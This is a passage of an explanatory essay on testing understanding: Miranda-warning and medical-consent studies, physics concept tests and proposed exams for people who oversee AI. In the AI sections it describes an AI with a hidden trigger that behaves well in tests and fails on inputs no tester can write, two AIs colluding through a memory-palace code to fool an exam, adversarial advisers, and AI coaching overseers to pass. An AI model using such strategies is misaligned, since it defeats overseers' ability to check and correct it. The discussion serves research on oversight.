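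The two kinds of test seem to give the same result when an explanation is badly wrong. Baer and colleagues describe other researchers' experiments in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds and architectural styles with an AI's help. They found that inaccurate explanations also make people worse at predicting an AI. They argue that prediction is a minimum requirement, because an explanation that doesn't help people predict a simple AI in a controlled experiment is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. This seems right when people know little about the subject and have to rely on the explanation. But someone who recognises churros can correct the AI without being able to predict it, so a low prediction score is weaker evidence against an overseer who knows the subject well.

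## Studies that give the same people several kinds of test

Most of the studies described so far gave people only one kind of test, so they can't show whether someone who restates a claim well would also predict well with it. Researchers in law, medicine and physics teaching have come closer to answering this by giving the same people several tests on the same information. Many people passed one test and failed another.

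### Police warnings

American police must give four warnings before they question someone in custody. The suspect may stay silent, and anything they say can be used against them in court. They may have a lawyer before and during questioning, and will get one free if they can't afford one. These are called Miranda warnings, after a 1966 Supreme Court case. Suspects can give up, or waive, these rights, but a court should accept a confession only if the waiver was voluntary, knowing and intelligent.

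Many suspects are teenagers, but judges had little evidence about how teenagers understood the warnings. The psychologist Thomas Grisso designed four tests with lawyers and described them in *Competence of Juveniles to Waive Rights* (1979).

| Test | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Says what each warning means in their own words | "You have to remain silent" gets no marks for the first warning |
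| Recognition | Decides whether other sentences mean the same as a warning | A sentence promising a free social worker does not mean the same as the fourth warning |
| Vocabulary | Defines six words used in the warnings | "Interrogation" |
| Function | Answers questions about pictures of a suspect with the police, with a lawyer and in court | Why does the lawyer need to know what really happened? |

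The paraphrase test is a restating test. The function test is close to a prediction test, because the person must say what the rights will do for a suspect in a situation that the warnings don't describe. Answers on both tests get two marks if adequate, one if questionable and none if wrong. A panel of lawyers and psychologists agreed on what counted as adequate, and nobody needed sophisticated language to get full marks.

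Grisso gave the paraphrase test to 431 juveniles, most of them held in a detention centre in St. Louis County, Missouri. Only 21% explained all four warnings adequately, and 55% got at least one completely wrong.

| Warning | Adequate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You may stay silent | 89% | 9% |
| What you say can be used against you in court | 63% | 24% |
| You may have a lawyer before and during questioning | 30% | 45% |
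| You will get a lawyer free if you can't afford one | 86% | 5% |

Juveniles who got the second warning wrong usually thought it was about swearing or lying to the police. Many thought the third meant they could have a lawyer only later, in court. Adults did better. *Addressing Relative Criteria for Miranda Waivers* (Kelley, 2014) reports that about 23% of the 260 adults in Grisso's research got at least one warning completely wrong.

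### Restating a right and misjudging what it does

Nearly nine in ten juveniles could restate the first warning, which is about the right to silence. But of the 199 juveniles who took the function test, 55% thought that a judge could take that right away, and 62% thought that a suspect could be punished for using it. A teenager who believes either of these things has little reason to stay silent, even if they can explain that they are allowed to.

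These are percentages for groups, and Grisso doesn't seem to have counted how many individuals restated the right correctly and also misjudged it, but we can roughly estimate the number. Of the 199 juveniles who took the function test, 160 had also been in the larger study. If the 199 did as well on the paraphrase test as the 431, 89% of them restated the right to silence adequately. Even if the other 11% all thought that a judge could take the right away, another 44% would have restated it adequately and thought so too. That is about half of those who passed the paraphrase test on this warning. If the errors overlapped less, the share could be as high as 62%.

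The vocabulary test suggests a reason. Only 27% of juveniles and fewer than half of adults could adequately define the word "right". Most people described it as something you are allowed to do and left out that nobody may take it away. Someone who thinks of silence as a permission can paraphrase the warning correctly but will reasonably expect that a judge can withdraw the permission.

The pattern was reversed for lawyers. Only 30% of juveniles adequately restated the right to have a lawyer before and during questioning, but 80% could describe the lawyer's job of defending the suspect, so at least half knew what a lawyer was for but didn't adequately restate the right. A restating test therefore isn't always the easier one to pass. The two questions also covered different facts, because the warning is mainly about when the suspect can have a lawyer and doesn't explain what lawyers do.

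People can fail the function test, like the transfer question about the missing enzyme, because of facts that nobody told them. Grisso describes a study in which a researcher watched a public defender talk at length with a boy he had been assigned to represent. At the end, the boy asked when his lawyer would arrive.

Juveniles may also lose marks on the function test for correctly predicting what a lawyer would do. Examiners mark answers against how the law is supposed to work, and in the 1970s juvenile courts often worked differently. Grisso cites research in which many defence lawyers said they would tell the court if a young client admitted guilt to them. A teenager who had met such a lawyer might expect lawyers to pass on what they heard, and that answer would be marked wrong. The examiner has to decide whether the question is about the rule or about what will really happen, and say which.

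### The revised tests

Grisso and two colleagues later revised the tests. They simplified the wording, added a fifth warning (that the suspect can stop the questioning at any time) and lengthened the vocabulary test to 16 words. Kelley compared the scores of 183 juveniles in custody with those of 103 adults in jail. Both groups had an average verbal IQ of about 82. The last column of the table gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations.

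| Test | Maximum | Juveniles | Adults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 10 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 0.73 |
| Recognition | 15 | 11.8 | 13.0 | 0.55 |
| Vocabulary | 32 | 20.2 | 25.5 | 1.02 |
| Function | 30 | 23.6 | 26.2 | 0.75 |

The scores also rose with age in different ways. Paraphrasing improved quickly in the early teens and then levelled off, while people over 30 still did better on the function test than those aged 19 to 23. If both tests measured a single ability, we might expect the scores to improve together. But Kelley compared people of different ages and didn't follow anyone as they grew up. The older adults had also been arrested more often than the juveniles, though the number of arrests did not predict scores.

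*Juveniles' Miranda Comprehension*, a study of 183 juveniles using the same revised tests, concludes that they found the function test harder than the paraphrase test, and that they had particular trouble with the right to silence. The totals in the table suggest the reverse, because juveniles got 79% of the marks on the function test and 63% on the paraphrase test. But the function total is raised by easy questions, such as the five about what the police are trying to do, on which juveniles in Grisso's original study averaged 9.1 out of 10. An examiner who wants to compare restating with predicting should therefore do it one right at a time.

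Scores on the paraphrase test also depend on how much help the examiner gives. The standard procedure lets the examiner ask for clarification when an answer is vague, which police officers reading out a warning seldom do. *The MRCI with Juvenile Detainees* re-marked the records of 231 juveniles, counting only their first answers. Most scores changed little, but for about 16% of the juveniles, percentile rank on the paraphrase test fell by 60% or more. For some people, then, whether the examiner marks the first answer or the final one matters as much as which test is used.

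### Consent to treatment

Doctors sometimes need to decide whether a patient is able to consent to treatment. Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum developed an interview for this, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease* describes its four parts. For *understanding*, the patient paraphrases what the doctor told them (0 to 6 points). For *appreciation*, the patient says whether the information applies to them and whether the treatment might help (0 to 4 points). The other two parts cover reasoning about the options and stating a choice.

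Suppose a doctor tells a severely depressed woman that a drug helps most people with her illness. She may repeat this accurately, and even explain how the drug works, while remaining certain that nothing could help her. She would score high on understanding but low on appreciation. A restating test can't detect her lack of appreciation, because her account of what the doctor said is correct.

In 1995, Grisso and Appelbaum tested 92 patients in hospital with depression. According to *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, 22 of them were impaired in understanding, appreciation or reasoning, including 11 who were impaired in appreciation. A paraphrasing test alone would probably have missed some of these 11, though some may also have had trouble paraphrasing.

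Appreciation is harder to mark fairly than understanding, because a patient may deny that a diagnosis applies to them when the diagnosis is wrong. The interviewer therefore has to ask for the patient's reasons, and should not take marks off for a disagreement with a sensible basis. The same would apply to an overseer who can restate an AI system's claim but doesn't believe it, since their disbelief might be the most useful thing they contribute.

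A clear decision is weak evidence of understanding or appreciation. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, 76 patients with the disease averaged 1.8 out of 2 for stating a choice, but only 3.5 out of 6 for understanding and 2.7 out of 4 for appreciation. They did worst on the benefits and risks of the treatment, averaging 0.7 out of 2.

The interview leaves the final decision to the doctor. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that the manual sets no pass mark and gives no total score for competence. Leaving out a total seems sensible, since a patient could otherwise make up for poor appreciation by paraphrasing well.

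### Consent to research

People who volunteer for medical research face a similar problem, which Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named the *therapeutic misconception* in 1982. Someone with this misconception assumes that a clinical trial will be run for their personal benefit, as ordinary treatment is. Doctors choose a patient's treatment because they think it is best for that patient, but a trial follows a fixed plan designed to find out which treatment works better.

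Many trials assign treatments at random. A volunteer can restate this ("a computer picks which drug I get") and still believe that the doctor will make sure they get the right one. The examiner could reveal this mistake with a transfer question: "If your doctor thought the new drug would suit you better, would you be more likely to get it?" A volunteer who understands random assignment will say no.

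Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues combined the results of 103 studies in a 2015 meta-analysis, *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*. About 76% of volunteers understood that they could leave the trial at any time, and about 75% that taking part was voluntary. About 70% understood the purpose of the study and 67% its risks, but only 53% understood what a placebo was and 52% that treatments were assigned at random. About 62% did not have the therapeutic misconception.

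Volunteers did best on the parts of consent that resemble ordinary life, such as being free to leave, and worst on the parts that make a trial different from ordinary care. How the question was asked probably matters too. Although 67% understood the risks, only 55% could name one, perhaps because people had to recognise the right answer in some studies and produce it in others. But these figures come from different studies with different questions, so we can't use them to work out how many people could describe random assignment and still had the misconception.

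### Physics students who can calculate

Students taking a physics exam usually have to calculate something, such as the speed of a ball after two seconds. In the 1980s, researchers began asking students questions with no numbers in them, and the answers were much worse than physics teachers expected. The teachers had assumed that a student who could do the calculations understood the physics.

The best-known collection of such questions is the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test that David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (2013) explains that the test grew out of evidence that many students start and finish physics courses with ideas that contradict what the course teaches. The wrong answers include common mistakes. In one question, a heavy truck hits a small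 car, and students have to say which exerts the greater force on the other. Many choose the truck, but by Newton's third law the two forces are equal.

Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, wrote in *Peer Instruction* (1997) that after a couple of months all students can recite Newton's third law and most can use it in numerical problems. When he gave his own class the Force Concept Inventory, one student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or how she really thought about these things. She evidently had two sets of answers, and ordinary exams had tested only one.

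Mazur then put two questions about electric circuits in the same exam. One was a standard problem in which students had to calculate a current and a voltage. The other showed three identical light bulbs connected in a row to a battery, with an open switch on a wire that bypassed the third bulb. Students had to predict how the brightness of each bulb would change when the switch closed. The third bulb goes out because the current bypasses it, and the other two get brighter. Physicists tend to find the bulb question much easier than the calculation.

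About half the students got similar marks on both questions. About 40% did substantially worse on the question about the bulbs, and about 10% did substantially worse on the calculation. Some of these differences must be luck, because a single question is a rough measure of ability, but luck alone should not make students do worse on the bulb question four times as often as on the calculation.

The bulb question asks for a prediction without calculation, as de Regt's condition requires. The standard problem also asks for a kind of prediction. Mazur's students therefore performed differently on two prediction tests, one they could pass by choosing the right equations and another that required them to picture the current going round the circuit.

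More practice at calculating doesn't seem to improve understanding much. In 2002 Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak reported on 27 Korean students who had each solved between 300 and 2,900 standard physics problems, about 1,500 on average. The students still had many of the usual difficulties with basic mechanics, and those who had solved more problems understood the concepts hardly any better. The sample was small, and none of the students had solved fewer than 300 problems, so the study can't show whether the first hundred help. *Teaching vs. learning* reviews a larger body of work and reaches a similar conclusion about courses that emphasise derivations and problem solving. It also cites studies in which students could not explain their own solutions.

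Low scores on the Force Concept Inventory may also reflect how little time a course spent on the tested topics. Caballero, Greco and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing large lecture mechanics curricula using the Force Concept Inventory*, studied more than 5,000 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Students on a traditional course scored higher than students on a newer one called Matter & Interactions, even after the researchers allowed for earlier scores and grades. The traditional course had also spent more of its lectures and homework on the topics in the test. Students on the newer course may have understood what they were taught just as well, but lost marks on topics their course covered less.

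### How two tests of one ability can disagree

Two unreliable tests will have a low correlation even if they measure the same ability. This means that people who do well on one are not especially likely to do well on the other. A low correlation is the usual evidence that two tests measure separate abilities, but it is not enough to show that restating and predicting draw on separate abilities unless the tests are reliable.

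A test's *reliability* is the correlation we would expect between people's scores on it and their scores on an equivalent test, if their ability stayed the same. A test with a reliability of 1 has no random error, while one with a reliability of 0 is all random error. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how this affects the correlation between two tests:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

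Kelley reports reliabilities between 0.54 and 0.75 for the revised Miranda tests among juveniles in custody. These figures measure how well the answers within each test agree with one another, a common way to estimate reliability. If a restating test had a reliability of 0.75, a prediction test had a reliability of 0.54, and both measured exactly the same ability, the observed correlation between them would be √(0.75 × 0.54), or about 0.64, even though the true correlation would be 1.

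Suppose that 100 people take both tests, their scores follow bell curves, and the top half pass each test. With a correlation of 0.64, about 36 people will pass both tests and 36 will fail both. Another 14 will pass only the restating test, and 14 will pass only the prediction test. In this example, all 28 of these mixed results come from random error, but a researcher might mistakenly describe the first 14 as people who can restate a claim but not use it.

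Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. In Grisso's figures, 89% of people could restate the right to silence and 45% knew that a judge can't take it away. Even if everyone who knew the second could also do the first, the correlation between passing one and passing the other would be only 0.32, the highest possible with those pass rates. A test can also be too easy to distinguish between people. In *Coercion, competence, and consent in offenders with personality disorder*, at least half of the 155 people who completed the MacArthur interview got full marks for appreciation, so the scores could not measure any differences in appreciation among those people.

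Skill with words can raise the correlation between two tests that both depend on it, and lower it when only one test requires people to explain themselves, because a shy or inarticulate person will do worse only on that one. In Grisso's study, paraphrase scores had a correlation of 0.67 with vocabulary scores and 0.55 with recognition scores, even though the recognition test covered the same four warnings as the paraphrase test and the vocabulary test only asked about single words. The paraphrase and vocabulary tests both required people to express themselves aloud. People with higher IQs also did better on both, and holding IQ constant lowers the 0.67 to about 0.55.

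Grisso also found that the marks for different warnings on the paraphrase test mostly correlated at between 0.2 and 0.35. A juvenile who could restate one warning was only slightly more likely to be able to restate another. This is partly random error, because single questions are unreliable. A correlation of 0.3 between one restating question and one prediction question may therefore be no lower than the correlation between two restating questions.

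The disagreements between tests still matter. Random error would produce varied mistakes, but 55% of juveniles made the same mistake about the judge. An employer or a court doesn't need to know whether restating and predicting are separate abilities or easier and harder tests of the same ability. Either way, a juvenile who has correctly restated the right to silence is about as likely as not to think that a judge can cancel it.

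A study could settle the theoretical question by giving each person two restating tests and two prediction tests on the same claims, on different days, with all four tests about equally difficult. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.7, there would be no reason to think that the two kinds of test measured different things. If tests of the same kind had a correlation of 0.7 but restating and prediction tests had a correlation of only 0.35, Spearman's formula would put the true correlation between restating and predicting at 0.5, and random error could not explain the difference.

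## Proposed examinations for people who oversee AI

Exams for students, patients and suspects rely on an examiner who knows the right answers. When an AI system's abilities in a subject surpass those of everyone available to check it, there may be nobody who can write or mark the exam. Several AI safety researchers have designed exams for overseers in this situation. They published the designs as blog posts without reporting any trials, and some pointed out serious problems with their own ideas.

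### One question from a million

An AI's statement can be true and still mislead. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *True understanding comes from passing exams*, gave the example of an AI that recommends a strategy because it will reduce cancer, and doesn't mention that this is because everyone will be dead. Other true statements are so technical that nobody can use them. Armstrong therefore wanted to reward an AI for leaving a person able to answer questions about what it had told them. His exam works like this:

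1. Two AIs start with the same beliefs about a subject, expressed as probabilities.
2. The designers fix a very large set of yes/no questions, choosing ones to which both AIs think "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. For every question, the set also contains its negation.
3. The first AI receives new evidence, updates its beliefs and explains to a person what it has learned.
4. The designers draw one question at random. The second AI, which hasn't seen the new evidence, puts the question into words the person can follow.
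5. The person answers yes or no, and the designers reward both AIs if the answer is right.

For example, the first AI might read the results of a trial of drugs A and B and explain them to a pharmacist. The pharmacist might then have to say whether B's level more than doubles in patients over 70 who take both drugs. Armstrong expected most questions to start as formal statements that no pharmacist could read, so he needed a second AI to put them into words.

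Each rule closes off a way to pass without understanding.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The designers draw one question from a very large set | Memorising the answers |
| The first AI doesn't know which question is coming | Telling the person the answer in advance |
| The second AI hasn't seen the new evidence | Hinting at the answer when wording the question |
| The second AI never hears from the person | Working out the answer from what the person was told |
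| Both answers are about equally likely, and the set includes negations | Always answering "no" |
| The exam takes place at random, after a small share of conversations | Explaining carefully only when an exam is due |

Suppose the set contains 1,000,000 questions and the person memorises the answers to 1,000 of them. They get those right and half of the rest by guessing, so their expected accuracy is 0.1% + 99.9% × 0.5, or 50.05%. (If they also recognise the negations of the questions they memorised, it is 50.1%.)

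An examiner can learn almost nothing about a person from a single yes/no answer, since a guesser is right half the time. Armstrong's exam is mainly a way to train the explainer, whose average over thousands of conversations is informative. An employer certifying one pharmacist would still need a test with hundreds or thousands of questions, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham recommend.

Like any test of the overseer, the exam can't show whether the explainer is right, because the answer key may just be the first AI's updated beliefs. The exam also requires its designers to read an AI's beliefs as probabilities, which nobody can yet do reliably with a language model.

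### Armstrong's critics

One reader asked what would stop the first AI from explaining something easy and irrelevant. Armstrong replied that neither AI chooses the questions, so an irrelevant explanation wouldn't help the person answer them.

Armstrong found another objection harder to answer. A commenter suggested that the first AI could compress its advice into a short code and have the person memorise it as a memory palace, an imagined building furnished with objects that are easy to recall. Armstrong pointed out that the second AI receives nothing from the person and so can't read the code. The commenter replied that the second AI doesn't need to read it, because it could reword a question about proteins as "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color". The person could then picture the object and answer correctly without learning anything about proteins.

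Armstrong conceded that this could work but thought it would be fragile, because both AIs have to know the exact sequence of objects, and the designers might be able to break the scheme by making the AIs less certain about each other. He didn't know whether memorised data would do better than something like real understanding with over a billion possible questions.

Another objection in the same discussion was that suitable questions may not exist. A machine must be able to generate them in enormous numbers, and people must be unable to understand them until the second AI rewords them. The commenter could only think of questions such as whether the 2,356th number describing some system will be larger than 21.783 at a given time, and no rewording would make that meaningful to a pharmacist. This seems to me the more serious practical problem, because the exam can't be given without suitable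 questions.

### The questions that matter

Suppose that 1% of the questions concern a hazard, such as whether the two drugs together can stop a patient's heart. An AI that misleads the pharmacist on those questions and explains everything else perfectly lowers the pharmacist's expected score by at most one percentage point, from 100% to 99%. An AI could also neglect those questions without any motive to deceive. A pharmacist can only listen for so long, so an AI that is rewarded for exam results should spend the time on whatever helps with the most questions.

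The designers would also be slow to notice. If they hold the exam after one conversation in a thousand, a question about the hazard will come up about once in 100,000 conversations, and a single wrong answer will look like an ordinary mistake.

An examiner who knows the hazard can fix this by making half the questions about it, so the same omission lowers the score by up to 50 points. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's limit on ridiculous answers would also help, if missing a lethal risk counts as ridiculous. A random sample of 300 questions has a 95% chance of including at least one about the hazard. But both remedies require the examiner to recognise the hazard, and the overseer may be relying on the AI to find it.

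Armstrong (2017), in *Understanding the important facts*, accepted that his exam mostly rewards knowledge of things people don't care about, giving a fact about air pressure in Antarctica as much weight as whether there are still free humans. He proposed another condition, under which a person understands the important facts about a possible world if no short statement would both make their picture of it more accurate and radically change how good they think it is. His example was the statement that everyone in the world is under the influence of brain slugs. For the pharmacist, such a statement might be "at twice its usual level, B stops the heart".

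A true statement can also alarm people unnecessarily, so Armstrong added that a statement doesn't count if further true information would reverse its effect. For example, the "brain slugs" might turn out to be a popular kind of hat. But a clever speaker may be able to reverse the effect of almost any warning. The word "short" is also a problem, since some hazards take a long time to explain. Somebody also has to look for the missing statements, most plausibly a second AI that knows as much as the first and is rewarded for finding them.

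### An adviser who is trying to mislead

Paul Christiano designed a test around an opponent of roughly that kind in *Advisor games*. He suggested that a person who understands why a decision is good can tell it from a bad one by examining explanations of the two, without having to try both.

In an advisor game, two AI advisors each propose a decision, such as a diagnosis, to a human judge. The friendly advisor tries to get the judge a good result and the adversarial advisor tries to get them a bad one, but the judge doesn't know at the start of each round which is which. Each advisor can cite past cases, suggest calculations and point out flaws in the other's argument, and the judge then accepts one of the decisions. The friendly advisor and the judge succeed only if the judge gets good results whatever the adversarial advisor does. In one of Christiano's examples, a computer vision system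 is understandable by this standard if it can convince a blind person that its output is correct.

A rare hazard matters more here than in Armstrong's exam, because a judge who makes a fatal decision loses the value of a life rather than one mark in a hundred, and the opponent has a strong incentive to look for gaps in the judge's knowledge.

The game only makes sense for tasks that the judge can't do alone, because otherwise the judge can ignore both advisers. Christiano suggested that researchers could practise on easier tasks by handicapping the judge. For example, the judge might have to keep their eyes closed while the advisers argue about a picture.

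Christiano himself found a serious flaw. Suppose everyone knows that a certain diagnostic program works well, and the friendly adviser simply runs it. When the advisers disagree, the judge only has to find out which of them really ran the program, and can do so in a few steps:

1. Each adviser commits to a full record of the computation, using a cryptographic method that prevents either of them from changing it later.
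2. The judge asks both what state the program was in halfway through.
3. If they agree on that, their disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first.
4. The judge keeps halving the disputed part until a single step is left, then checks that step.

For a program that takes a billion steps, about 30 rounds are enough, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. The judge can reach the right diagnosis every time without any idea why the patient has that disease. The game was meant to remove the need to trust the algorithm, but as Christiano says, this strategy only removes the need to trust the adviser.

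He listed four possible fixes and thought none of them very satisfactory. Designers could restrict what the advisers record about their training, so that neither can prove it followed the trusted procedure. They could choose a judge who doesn't know which algorithms are reliable, or make the judge use a simple method that would work for many different tasks. Finally, they could inspect each strategy and reject any that amounts to trusting an algorithm. But they would then need to recognise understanding already, and the game was supposed to define it.

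The result also depends on how good the opponent is. If a research team builds an eloquent friendly adviser, a judge who always believes the more eloquent speaker will do very well until someone builds an equally eloquent liar. Christiano therefore says whoever builds the opponent needs all the information that went into the friendly adviser. The judge can't safely choose the adviser with the better record either, because an adviser could deliberately use a model that does well on the cases the judge checks and fails on others.

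### Does the overseer need to understand everything?

An overseer can sometimes rule out harm without understanding much. If drug B is harmless at ten times its usual level, and drug A can't raise B's level more than threefold, a pharmacist can safely approve the combination without knowing anything about enzymes. An exam for this pharmacist would need to cover only those two limits. It would be much shorter than an exam on how the body handles drugs, and people who fail the longer exam might still be good at the job.

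Harm is harder to rule out when the system may be working against the overseer. A security engineer can watch every bit that leaves a computer and still not know whether the bits encode a holiday photo or stolen passwords. A system could hide an attack in a gap in the engineer's understanding, even one that seems unimportant.

An intermediate standard is that the overseer should know every fact that the system has learned and could act on. Someone who fits a straight line to data on house prices meets this standard, because they know everything the fitted line contains, even though they couldn't have worked out the best line by hand. Nobody can list what a large language model has learned, so an examiner can't yet set questions to this standard. The examiner can only ask about a list of particular harms, and the exam is limited by the quality of that list.

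### Forecasting what a model will do

Companies that build AI models also oversee them, and a regulator may want to know how well these companies understand their own products. Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes testing this with *prediction evaluations*, in which a company sees the results of some model evaluations and forecasts the results of others. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will give useful instructions for building a weapon.

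Suppose a company needs a licence to release a model and submits its own test results to a regulator. The regulator designs similar tests with more varied inputs. It puts the company's staff in a monitored room, where they can't run the tests on the model, and describes the tests in detail. The staff predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator compares their answers with what the model does. If they do little better than chance, the regulator might ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release or block the release.

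The regulator can also limit how much the staff know about the tests, how long they have and how much computing power they can use. Chan warns against limits so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model.

A company might also score well by giving the more common answer every time. The control group Chan suggests deals with this. Its members make the same forecasts but know only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing power was used to train it. If they get 88 out of 100 right and the company gets 90, the company has shown hardly any special knowledge of its model.

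Underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it, because the company may then release something dangerous. But if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, the company has a reason to exaggerate what its model can do. Suppose a company loses five points for a wrong "no" and one for a wrong "yes". If it thinks the model has probability p of succeeding, it expects to lose 5p by saying "no" and 1 − p by saying "yes", so it should say "yes" whenever p is above 1/6, or about 17%. Chan suggests marking the company's reasoning as well as its forecasts, or penalising companies that consistently overestimate. The regulator could also ask for probabilities instead of yes or no, score them for accuracy, and apply its own caution when it decides how to act on them.

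Chan isn't sure that prediction evaluations are worth the trouble. A company that doubts its results could run more tests without forecasting anything. And if everyone is about equally bad at these forecasts, a regulator can't use the scores to identify which companies understand their models.

### Failures that no tester can trigger

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Evan Hubinger (2023) also wants to examine what developers understand, but he is more sceptical of prediction tests. He worries that a model might behave well during tests because it is trying to deceive the people running them. Checking for this means competing against a capable adversary, so he would rather examine whether developers know what sort of model they have and why training produced it.

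Hubinger's main objection is that developers may forecast testable cases well but be wrong about the cases that matter, some of which nobody can test. He refers to RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has found the primes, although anyone given them could check them by multiplying. In principle, a model could behave well until its input contains those primes and then do something terrible. No tester can write that input, so the failure will never appear in a test result or in a forecast of one. A more realistic trigger might be some sign that the model is in real use, if testers cannot fake it.

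Testing can't distinguish "this model is safe" from "this model is safe in every case anyone can test", because both predict the same results. A regulator who initially thinks the first is nine times as likely as the second should still think so after a million successful tests.

Hubinger also doubts that forecasting takes much understanding. A developer could learn to predict a language model by studying the web pages it was trained on, or by training a similar model and observing it. The regulator could ban the use of other models and ask for finer forecasts, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word in hundreds of passages. Hubinger replied that the forecaster could treat a very capable model as a near-perfect predictor of web text and ignore how it works. A developer might also cheat by building a model that becomes simple and predictable during the exam, much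 as Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut their emissions during official tests.

One argument for prediction tests is that it may be very hard to predict a model's behaviour accurately across many kinds of input without knowing something about its inner workings. A high score would then be some evidence of understanding, and a low score would still be a good reason to delay a release. Hubinger mainly objects to treating a high score as proof that a model is safe, and he seems to be right about that.

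Hubinger set out what a better test would need:

- It should accept any method of reaching understanding, since the best methods may change.
- It should demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures.
- It should demand more understanding of more capable models.
- It should concern the worst case, rather than average performance on a narrow range of inputs.

Hubinger didn't know of a test that met these criteria. One candidate was *causal scrubbing*, in which researchers state which parts of a model matter for some behaviour, then disrupt the rest and see whether the behaviour survives. A developer could pass by claiming that every part matters. Another was the *auditing game*, in which investigators try to tell different models apart, but he said this tests the investigators' tools rather than their understanding of any one model. In the comments, he suggested asking developers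 to remove a fault only by deleting training data. Success would show that they know what the model learned from each example, but retraining a large model each time would be very expensive.

He also suggested that, if AI improves slowly enough, developers may only need to explain each failure after it happens. Such explanations are easier to require, but they are also easier to make up, and some failures may be so severe that nobody could ask for one afterward.

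No finite set of questions can satisfy the worst-case criterion, because the dangerous input may not be among them. Hubinger wants to check developers' reasons for thinking they understand a model, so his test would resemble an oral thesis defence more than a forecasting contest. Judges can mistake fluent answers for understanding, as they can in any restating test.

### When the explainer coaches

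Coaching makes all these exams less informative. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 overseers understood a claim, and 82% of those who passed understood it. Suppose an AI coaches everyone, and the pass rate rises from 30% to 80% among the 40 who don't understand the claim but stays at 90% among the 60 who do. Then 54 people who understand the claim pass, along with 32 who don't, up from 12. Only 63% of those who pass (54 of 86) understand the claim, so an employer who picked an overseer at random would do nearly as well, at 60%.

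The coaching has raised the number of passes from 66 to 86, but the number of overseers who understand is still 60. If the employer still assumes that only 30% of people who don't understand will pass, they will wrongly conclude that about 93 of the 100 overseers understand, because 90% of 93 plus 30% of 7 is about 86.

An AI can coach people without having seen the questions. If it is rewarded whenever someone passes, training may favour whichever phrases satisfy judges. Researchers have measured related effects in experiments with persuasive AI answers. A keystone set may not catch coached people, but an employer can check for coaching by having someone who has no contact with the AI write an equally difficult second exam on the same claims. If 86 people pass the usual exam and only 66 pass the new one, the extra 20 had probably learned to pass the usual exam without understanding the claims.

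### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of these systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. According to Safeguards AI's *Article 14 Human Oversight* (2025), the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output properly, decide when to disregard or override that output, and step in or stop the system. Article 14 also covers awareness of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

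The understanding Article 14 calls for is mostly of the system, not of each claim it makes. A recruiter should know, for example, that the software is unreliable for people who have changed careers, and that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of doing the job well. A prediction test would suit the first point, and a restating test might be enough for the second. But Article 14 doesn't mention either kind of test or set a pass mark.

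Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements* interprets this as a duty to name people whose competence the organisation has documented. The law doesn't specify what the document should contain, so an employer might file a certificate of attendance from a training course, which is even weaker evidence of understanding than repeating a claim word for word.

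Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to apply to uses such as recruitment and lending from 2 August 2026, but an amending law passed in July postponed this to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the technical standards meant to help companies comply are late. A test of overseers would fit naturally in those standards.

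No official guidance appears to specify a test for people who oversee AI yet. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that, under the drafts, a system can be high-risk even if a person is involved, and that human oversight is required to comply with the rules. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the drafts also discuss oversight measures but are neither final nor binding.

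The July amendment also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Article 4 used to require organisations to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, which includes understanding its risks. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The separate requirement in Article 26(2) remains, so from December 2027 an employer may have to convince a regulator that the person overseeing its recruitment software is competent. The employer will probably have to choose the test itself.

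## Experiments with people judging AI answers

In most experiments on oversight, a person reads an AI's answer to a hard question and says whether it is right, and researchers who know the correct answer score the verdict. An employer ultimately wants good verdicts from an overseer, but people can reach them without understanding the answer. If the AI is right on 75% of the questions, someone who approves every answer unread scores 75%. Someone who rejects a wrong answer only because they disliked its tone gets the same mark as someone who found the mistake.

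### Training a model to win approval

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. A wrong answer that looks right can score as high as a correct one.

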